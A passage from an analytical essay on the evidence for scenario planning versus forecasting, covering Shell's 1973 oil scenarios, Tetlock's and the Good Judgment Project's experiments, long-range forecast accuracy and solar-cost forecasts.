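The presentation persuaded top management to adopt scenario planning more widely, but it changed less than Wack had hoped. By his account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for a shortage over the following months. In 1973 the team dropped the B group and included the price rise in all its main scenarios. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. Wack thinks this version worked, but adds that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts. It is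 hard to tell how much of the change came from the scenarios and how much from the embargo.

### The prices in the scenarios

Shell's planners correctly predicted that the oil price would rise but far underestimated by how much. The figures below come from Jefferson, Shell, and the journalist Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, *The man who saw the future*.

| Price assumed or observed | Dollars per barrel |
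|---|---|
| Highest price considered in the January 1971 study | 2.75 by 1975, 3.50 by 1985 |
| Highest scenario in January 1973, "Energy Crisis" | 6.15 |
| Actual price just before the embargo | about 2.50 |
| Actual price after the embargo | about 11 |
| Actual price by 1975 | 13 |
| Actual peak after the 1979 Iranian revolution | 37 |

The "Energy Crisis" scenario allowed for a rise of $3.65, less than half the actual rise. Kleiner writes that in 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned of prices as high as $10. They may have said so in meetings, but the scenario book that Jefferson cites is better evidence, because Kleiner was writing thirty years later. An outcome so far above the highest scenario counts against the set as a guide to prices. The crisis also came two years earlier than the A group had assumed.

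Jefferson recalls giving Sir David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, a best guess of $10 to $12 a barrel for the period after the Tehran agreement. If that memory is right, a point forecast predicted the price more accurately than the scenarios did. But Jefferson published this recollection about fifty years later and cites no record from the time.

### What Shell did before and after October 1973

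Shell's best-documented use of the scenarios before the embargo was to warn governments. Barran discussed the early scenario work with the British prime minister in late 1971. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, used Wack's papers and British government archives to trace what followed. In a 1973 report known as the Pink Book, the planners urged consuming countries to save energy and develop alternatives to oil. That October they took this message to several governments. Wack had already concluded that governments would react only after the event.

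Kleiner says Shell's managers began to bring back ordinary cost-saving measures they had dropped during the years of rapid growth, but he gives no figures. The investment most clearly linked to the planners' work turned out badly. The planners had expected higher oil prices to help coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a company with a gas-cooled reactor design. Jimmy Davidson, who headed planning at the time, later said the planners' work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell eventually decided that it couldn't build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back the half share in 1981. The planners were right that oil would become expensive, but Shell couldn't tell from that alone which alternative would be profitable.

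Wack says that after the embargo Shell gave its national companies more freedom because the shock affected each country differently. Jefferson says that in 1975 he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners, who were considering a major expansion, that the apparent recovery was only customers refilling their stocks. In 1981, he says, he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the company's refining planners out of expanding in Europe. The editors' introduction to Wack's article adds that Shell sold its excess oil that year, before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling. These claims are specific enough to investigate, but the evidence for Jefferson's is his own account.

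Shell says the 1973 scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. This is the largest claim made for the scenarios and the least supported, since Shell gives no breakdown of the gains and no estimate of what it would have done otherwise. The same history says that all major choices involve many inputs, and Shell now describes scenarios on its website as one of many inputs that may influence strategy.

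Forbes called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s, and Kleiner points to its later rise to become one of the industry's two leaders. The other was Exxon, whose success Kleiner doesn't credit to scenarios. The price rise also brought very large profits to oil companies generally, so Shell's results after 1973 can't show what its scenarios contributed.

### Other accounts of the same events

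Wack's 1985 article describes planners who see a crisis coming and slowly teach managers to see it too. Later accounts by people from Shell are less flattering. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the practice. They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the 1970s oil crises, better than other companies. Their finding carries some weight because both think highly of scenarios. They believe scenarios written for a particular project or country helped decisions directly, while global ones helped only indirectly.

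Jefferson makes the more personal criticism that Wack and Newland, the two senior planners, were "incorrigible optimists" who gave too little attention to colleagues' warnings about instability in the Middle East. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opponents would overthrow the Shah of Iran, but only one other member of the scenario team agreed. The Shah fell in 1979. Jefferson is also an interested witness, since the account shows its author being right and more famous colleagues being wrong.

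Andersson (2021), who worked from Wack's papers too, argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell also used scenarios to persuade its managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had a useful role. The scenarios often set a prosperous world of open markets against a declining one dominated by state action. Turnbull reads the Pink Book in a similar way. If consuming countries showed that they could use less oil, producers would have less power over them, and there would be less reason to nationalise Shell's business.

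Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, attributes the method's later prestige largely to the growing market for business "thought leaders". According to Turnbull, Fosbrook also doubts whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull disagrees, citing Wack's papers as evidence that they did.

Wack says that the team wrote the B group of scenarios to destroy the assumptions behind managers' existing plans. This persuasive purpose is a reason not to treat the 1972 scenarios as a neutral survey of what might happen, though it doesn't make his analysis of the oil market wrong.

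### A forecast inside the scenarios

Even the favourable version of the story is weak evidence that scenarios anticipate events better than forecasts do. It concerns one company and one event, and people chose it as an example after they knew what had happened. Between 1971 and 2013 Shell's planners produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates, usually with at least two scenarios in a round, so some would have resembled later events by luck. A fair test would also include companies that used scenarios and missed the crisis, and companies that anticipated it without them.

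Other oil companies also foresaw supply problems. Andersson mentions a 1967 BP study that expected limits on supply because of OPEC, the producing countries' cartel, and Turnbull notes that other companies warned governments of shortages. Kleiner writes that Wack and Newland believed everybody in the industry knew the old stability was ending, and that the real problem was that nobody was prepared to act.

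The decisive step in Wack's reasoning was also close to a forecast. By 1973 every scenario the team took seriously included a large rise in the oil price, and the open questions were when it would come and how countries would respond. The team could have expressed the same analysis as a probability, for example a 90% chance that the price would at least double by 1980. Wack's success supports studying the interests of the people who control an outcome instead of extending a trend, but it doesn't show that several scenarios are better than one forecast based on the same study.

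Wack argues more generally that forecasts fail when people need them most, because forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. He cites Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who tracked the best-known American economic forecasters from 1970. They did well for more than half of the period but made four large errors, all when growth or inflation changed sharply. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts for 1982 was 2.1% growth, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

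This is good evidence that forecasters miss turning points, but not that scenario planners catch them. A fair comparison would also have to count the disruptions that planners prepared for but never happened.

### The defenders' reply

Advocates who reject accuracy as a test of scenarios judge them by whether they improve decision makers' understanding. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) argues that planners should above all identify the forces at work and make sure that decision makers understand them. Wilkinson and Kupers quote a member of Shell's team who refused congratulations for predicting high oil prices, saying that the planners were not forecasters but managers' "personal trainers". Wack had come to the same view after the disappointment of 1972, when he turned from producing a good document to changing how managers pictured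 the world.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the $6.15. A manager who understood why producers would gain by restricting output could probably adjust to $11 faster than one who had never expected more than $2.75. But if the scenarios were meant to change managers' assumptions, they should be judged by how far those assumptions had changed before the embargo, not by how closely the scenarios resembled it. The closest measure of that change is Wack's estimate that at most a third of the decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios.

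### Later hits and misses

Shell's later record is mixed. Cornelius and colleagues report that its 1982 scenarios included a sharp fall in oil prices, and that one from 1984 put the price at $18 by 1986 or 1987. Prices collapsed at the end of 1985. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland were slow to prepare for this, and that a 1979 scenario for Shell's European business had described the fall. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, top management largely ignored the global scenarios in the 1980s, and the company came close to ending its scenario work at least three times.

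Sometimes every scenario in a set shared a wrong assumption. Both 1998 scenarios assumed that globalisation would advance, under the slogan "There Is No Alternative". Soon afterwards, world trade talks in Seattle broke down amid violent protests, and the planners had to ask whether their assumption still held. Cornelius and colleagues say that Shell's planners also missed or underestimated the rise of China and the new scale of global terrorism. They doubt that traditional forecasting would have done better, but they don't test this.

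For its 2007 scenarios, Shell built a detailed model of the world's energy system. Within a few years, the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear accident did not fit the model. It was still useful in 2008 because planners had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession. Within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, they gave Shell's executives scenarios for recession and recovery.

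### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

There is more evidence of how many other companies use scenarios than of what they gain from them. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz surveyed 77 large companies and found that formal foresight work, which is broader than scenario planning, added value by helping companies notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. These benefits are plausible, but none is a measure of profit or growth, and a survey like this can't show how the companies would have done without the work.

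How a company follows up on its scenarios may matter as much as the scenarios themselves. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a historical review by a veteran futurist, found that scenarios influenced corporate decisions in cases where the team that wrote them stayed together to carry out its conclusions. Kleiner describes a project where this didn't happen, for an internet service provider at the height of the dot-com boom. Three of its four scenarios described great success, and in the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner couldn't get the group to take "Gruel" seriously, and the company no longer exists. Kleiner thinks it might have survived by building up cash, but its managers didn't prepare for "Gruel", which turned out to be the right scenario.

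## Experiments on scenario thinking and forecast accuracy

Case histories such as Shell's can't show what managers would have done without the scenarios. Experimenters can try to estimate this by giving scenarios to only some people. Most of their experiments are small, though, and the results are mixed.

### Why a detailed story can mislead

Adding an event to a story can never make it more likely, yet people often judge as if it did. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In one of their experiments, participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, were split into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended,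 and gave higher probabilities. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest that people might similarly rate a war between the United States and China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war between them with any cause.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

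$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The steps of a good scenario are usually not independent, because earlier events help cause later ones. The chance of all five happening could be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how the steps are connected. The maximum is 80% because a scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step.

These findings matter when people use scenarios to judge what is likely, but not much when planners write them only to test a plan.

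### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve experts' probabilities. The book's main study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Questions typically had three possible answers, for example that a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, writes that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance.

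Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories "foxes". The foxes had better calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs.

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a way to reduce overconfidence, so Tetlock tested them by asking his experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

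The experts had divided a vague possibility, the break-up of Canada, into specific stories. In one, Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story seemed more likely once an expert had pictured it, but the experts didn't lower their probabilities for the other outcomes enough to compensate. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158%, an outcome rated at 40% has only about 25% of the total.

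The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. The effect was strongest among foxes, especially those who specialised in the country concerned. Hedgehogs dismissed the stranger possibilities and so avoided the error. Collins reports that after a surprising event, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Foxes' readiness to change their beliefs is useful when the news is real, but it may also lead them to respond to events they have only imagined, and specialists can imagine such events in more detail.

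The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured in only two countries and against the one way events turned out. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who gave a break-up of Canada a substantial chance may not have been far wrong. The total of 158%, however, would have been an error whatever happened, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%.

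Caplan concluded that the scenario consultants were overconfident about their method. His criticism is fair when consultants promise better probabilities, but the forecasters' error looks easy to correct, because they can learn to check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

### A randomised test of scenario training

The forecasting tournament described earlier, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, included a test of scenario training that incorporated that correction. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25.

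Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to expect too much change and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Scenario training also covered identifying the drivers of events and considering best and worst cases, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. Probability training taught people to start with a reference class, meaning a group of similar past events, and to average estimates from models, polls and experts. It also covered extending trends and avoiding overconfidence.

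Over the 85 questions that closed that year, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none (reported p < 0.001). If the training had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Forecasters with probability training were more accurate than those with scenario training, though this result is less certain (p = 0.026). If the two kinds of training were equally effective, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 40 trials.

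Mellers and colleagues also give average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
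| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week. Averaged across the three ways of working, it improved the score by 0.04 in that week and by less than 0.01 later. Probability training improved it by about 0.06 in the first week and 0.04 later. Perhaps thinking of more possibilities is most useful before much news has arrived. The pattern is only suggestive because Mellers and colleagues tested the effect of training in general in each period, not the effect of scenario training alone.

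Neither course had a huge effect. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues put the advantage of training at about 10%, which is impressive for 45 minutes of training. In the second year the organisers kept probability training and dropped scenario training. They reassigned the people who had taken the scenario course, some to the group with no training. This should have made it harder for probability training to show an advantage, but it still did on 114 new questions.

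This is better evidence than any case history about scenarios, because participants were randomly assigned to a method. But it doesn't test scenario planning as Shell practised it, since Shell's planners worked for months on one company's problems and meant their scenarios to change managers' assumptions rather than to produce probabilities. Both courses also warned people about common errors of judgement, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of scenario training came from imagining futures and how much from the warning about probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

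The questions were also short-range, staying open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Reference classes are easy to find for many questions of this kind, such as whether a leader will lose office by December. They are much harder to find for a new technology ten years from now, so probability training might lose some of its advantage there. The experiment did not test which kind of training works better for ten-year forecasts.

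### Do scenarios change decisions?

Other researchers have tested whether scenarios affect people's confidence and choices. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on managers' judgement, all of which used students. Two of these had opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their 50-year forecasts of quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, but the MBA students knew more about the topics they were forecasting, and either difference could explain the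 disagreement.

In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but this is weak evidence that they were, since people may feel good about a decision just because they put extra work into it. In a 1987 experiment on sales forecasting, which the search did not turn up, Schnaars and Topol found that giving people several scenarios did not make their forecasts more accurate.

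Phadnis and colleagues then ran three studies with freight experts, who advised American transport agencies on real investments with a 30-year horizon. Each expert first judged the investments without any scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of up to four scenarios, while keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. The experts spent a morning discussing their scenario and judged the investments again. In the first two studies, at a state transport department and an ocean port, the experts judged the investments a final time after seeing all the scenarios.

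The scenarios changed many opinions but not the overall level of confidence. At the port, nearly 70% of the judgements had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence only went from 0.811 to 0.814, where 1 means certainty. Experts who had been certain at the start were the least likely to change their minds after reading a single scenario. These results are a problem for the method because people often recommend it for reducing overconfidence.

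Reading just one scenario shifted the experts' judgements towards it. Of the judgements that changed at the port, 47% became more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% for investments that looked useful in the scenario the expert had read, and 31% for those that looked wasteful in it. The question was about the next 30 years in general, but each expert read a randomly assigned scenario, so their advice depended partly on which one they got. This is a good reason not to give a decision maker only one scenario.

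In the third study, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between four ways of investing in each type of infrastructure, from building specific projects to reserving money. They chose specific projects, the least flexible option, 65% of the time before the scenarios and 50% of the time afterwards. The share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. The study had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. A day of talking to colleagues might therefore have had the same effect. The experts also read in the questionnaire that the options differed in flexibility.

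*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. According to Columbia University's project description of the same title, one version of the tool presented best-estimate probabilities and the other presented alternative scenarios. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies. The main reason seems to be that they paid more attention to the worst cases.

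Whether these decisions were better depends on how accurate the probabilities were. Avoiding a disaster with a 1% chance may not be worth the sacrifice if the 1% is right, but the robust strategy is much more attractive if the real chance could easily be 20%. The experiment shows that scenarios make people more cautious, which is an improvement mainly when they have reason to distrust the forecast.

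In a different kind of problem, scenarios made decisions worse. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal asked people to forecast demand for a product and decide how much to make. Everyone saw figures for past demand, and some also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. Those who read the scenarios made less accurate forecasts, so their production decisions were further from optimal.

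Participants seem to have paid most attention to whichever scenario matched the latest figure. Suppose a product usually sells about 100 units a month and has just sold 120. The optimistic scenario would seem to explain the good month and suggest that more will follow, even if the 20 extra sales were luck. The two scenarios were supposed to balance each other, but they would push the forecast in one direction.

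These experiments don't really conflict, because they used different tasks and standards of success. Past sales are a decent guide to next month's sales, and a story mostly distracts forecasters from them. The fishery's past was a poorer guide to its future, so thinking about the worst case was more useful. A review by the European Environment Agency found that research on the effects of scenarios was limited, but somewhat encouraging about whether they help people make robust decisions. It also found that scenarios have less effect when they identify a threat nobody can do anything about.

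### How accuracy changes with the forecast horizon

Forecasts usually improve as the event gets closer. In the tournament's first year, the error scores of untrained people working alone fell from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last, a much larger improvement than either course produced. Confidence also became more reliable. When forecasters said they were 100% sure, they were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the time a question was open and about 90% in the final fifth.

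Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessing at three to five years, but that horizon depends heavily on the subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The researchers chose these slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

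The scores below use the halved Brier scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate column shows the score for using the average frequency of change as the forecast for every country. That frequency is calculated from the outcomes, so nobody could have known it in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
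| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores, including the base rate's, get worse with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. A better measure of skill is how far the forecasters beat the base rate. On borders, their score was about a third lower than the base rate's at ten years and only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' score was still half the base rate's at 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers in that time and 9% to the others.

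These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the evidence is limited. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status. The 1988 group included just four nuclear experts, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say they made accurate forecasts more likely by asking easy questions about a placid period. The study shows that some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show that the arrival of a new technology is one of them.

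The same study also checked whether people's probabilities for different horizons fitted together. If an event has the same chance $f$ in every period, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A 10% chance in five years should therefore become 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. The forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods, but those who began at 10% or more mostly raised them too little. Tetlock's earlier experts made the opposite mistake about Canada, giving too much probability to the outcomes they had imagined. Both groups may have focused on the story and neglected the arithmetic, with the experts adding too many vivid possibilities and the forecasters overlooking the extra years.

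Long-range forecasts can also appear more accurate than short-range ones if people ask different questions about the distant future. On PredictionBook, a public website where hobbyists record predictions, the average score (lower is better) was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. Many of the long-range questions were probably about striking events that were never likely, so the better score does not show that the distant future is easier to predict. Users still overestimated how often such events would happen, especially at long horizons.

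### When the worst case happens

Good average scores can be misleading when they depend on whether one rare event happens. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. Nobody can know whether the real chance was closer to 5% or 13%.

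Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability $f$ scores $-\ln f$, and lower is again better. Someone who gave a disaster 1% would score 4.6, and someone who gave it 10% would score 2.3. On the halved Brier scale they would score 0.98 and 0.81, a much smaller difference. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss rare disasters, and keeping people from dismissing them is also one of the main reasons for writing scenarios.

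### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in Foreign Affairs in October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenarios give too wide a view of the future and forecasts give too narrow a view. A government can't decide what to do from a set of scenarios in which China rises, stagnates or collapses. A forecast of whether two American sailors will die in a clash by December is precise, but the government can't use it to judge how far China will threaten its interests over the coming decades.

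Their solution is to write a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. Their example uses RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". For "Triumphant China" they suggest asking whether China will control, at the end of 2020, Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea. They also ask whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when China's international broadcaster will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

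The forecasts can be useful before any of the events happen. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can act on that immediately. A government shouldn't choose which scenario to believe based on a single answer, but if the whole cluster moves in one direction, it may be time to change strategy. Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be varied, so that analysts don't put too much weight on one sign that turns out not to matter. Analysts do need help telling which signs matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events of their time would matter to historians.

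The difficult part is the link between the questions and the scenarios. Suppose planners give "Triumphant China" a 25% chance. They think China would have a 40% chance of taking the island in that world and a 10% chance in the others. If China takes it, the probability of "Triumphant China" should rise to

$$\frac{0.25\times0.4}{0.25\times0.4+0.75\times0.1}\approx 57\%.$$

If the 40% should have been 12%, the probability should rise only to about 29%. Brier scores can measure how accurate the forecasters were about the island, but they can't be used to check the planners' view of what the island meant for 2050.

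Two of the three example questions now have answers. China did not control Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Neither answer is very informative, because the events in question were unlikely even if China was on its way to dominance. The best questions would have different answers in different scenarios, and they may be hard to find when the scenarios are set thirty years ahead.

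Some organisations have tried combining scenarios with forecasts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, launched a pilot project called Foretell, in which a crowd of forecasters answered short-range questions derived from larger scenarios about technology and security. CSET's *Future Indices* presents this as a way to judge which of the experts' broad predictions are more likely. RAND and Metaculus later published the similar procedure described earlier. These projects show that the combined method is workable, but nobody appears to have tested whether it leads to better forecasts or decisions than either method alone. The closest evidence comes from the tournament's scenario training, which combined imagining futures with a check on the probabilities. It improved accuracy, but by less than probability training did.

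AI may soon make a lack of forecasters less of an obstacle. At a June panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that AI systems might soon nearly match or overtake the best human forecasters. A government could then get forecasts on hundreds of questions for each scenario at little cost. Choosing the questions would still be difficult. At the same panel, Ezra Karger, who compares AI systems with human forecasters, advised researchers to start from what policymakers want to know rather than from the academic literature.

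## Solar power costs and emissions scenarios

Most of the forecasting experiments covered months or a few years. Solar power has a much longer record, and both forecasters and scenario writers have given figures for its future cost. A solar module, or panel, cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past costs alone could predict such changes.

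### Two ways to extend a cost trend

The simplest rule is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Forecasters call this a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The other common rule is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, which dates from 1936. Under this rule, cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

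$$C = C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $C_0$ is the cost when cumulative production was $Q_0$, and $b$ sets how fast the cost falls. If $b$ is 0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%.

When production grows at a steady rate, a rule that cuts costs by a fixed percentage each year gives almost the same forecast as one that cuts them by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, it doubled about every two years, and a 20% cut per doubling works out at about 11% a year. That is close to the fall of about 10% a year in module prices since 1980 that Farmer and Lafond found. *How well do experience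 curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules across many technologies and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more for policy. If Moore's law is right, solar gets cheaper whatever governments do, but if Wright's law is right, governments can make costs fall faster by buying more panels. Past data can't easily show which law is right, because production grew as time passed. Way and colleagues preferred Wright's law because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress. They also note that experience is correlated with things that lower costs, such as research, rather than lowering costs directly.

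### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond used the calendar-time rule and worked out how wrong its forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the log of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is its average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost, and the cost has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

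To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, take the latest cost and add $\tau$ times the average past change. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up each year, and the average past change is only an estimate of $\mu$, so any mistake in it also adds up. With $m$ past yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error is roughly

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. The second term is larger when the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back.

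Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each one, they started from a past year and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the six years of costs up to that point. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a surprise in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. They added a correction for this.

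They chose the size of the correction to match the errors, so the good fit is less impressive. But it still could have failed, because a single number had to fit 20 horizons. The test is also smaller than the count of 6,391 forecasts implies, because many of them overlap and well over half of the technologies are chemicals. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond accept that each technology's cost rises or falls in a given year for its own reasons. Their forecasts ignored those reasons, yet the size of the errors was still predictable. This is evidence against the view that many interacting causes always make forecasting hopeless.

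### A forecast for 2030

Farmer and Lafond's own solar forecast shows how the formula works. They had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with an average of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. The year 2030 was 17 years ahead, so the median forecast was

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10\times 17} \approx 0.15 \text{ dollars per watt.}$$

For the uncertainty, the simple formula gives

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{17 + \frac{17^2}{33}} \approx 0.76.$$

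The standard deviation is 0.76 in logs, so the price could easily be about twice or half the median. Correcting for persistent shocks raises the standard deviation to about 1.03. The 95% range then runs from about 2 cents to $1.13, and the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, compared with about 1% without the correction.

That range is very wide for a technology with such a steady record, and the uncertainty is a bigger problem when forecasting a date. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost has no trend. Extending both lines gives a point forecast that solar becomes cheaper in 2024. But if the rival's cost is as noisy as solar's, the chance that solar is cheaper is 50% in 2024 and only about 66% in 2030. Small errors in a slope cause large errors in the date when two lines cross, which is also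 a problem for forecasters who date AI milestones by extending a trend.

### What the scenarios projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections of solar costs. Research teams also publish projections using integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy and climate that the UN climate panel relies on. Way and colleagues compared both sets of projections with actual costs.

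In one comparison of 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020, none was close to the actual rate.

| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| All projections | less than 6% | less than 46% |
| Continuing a 10% trend | 10% | 65% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

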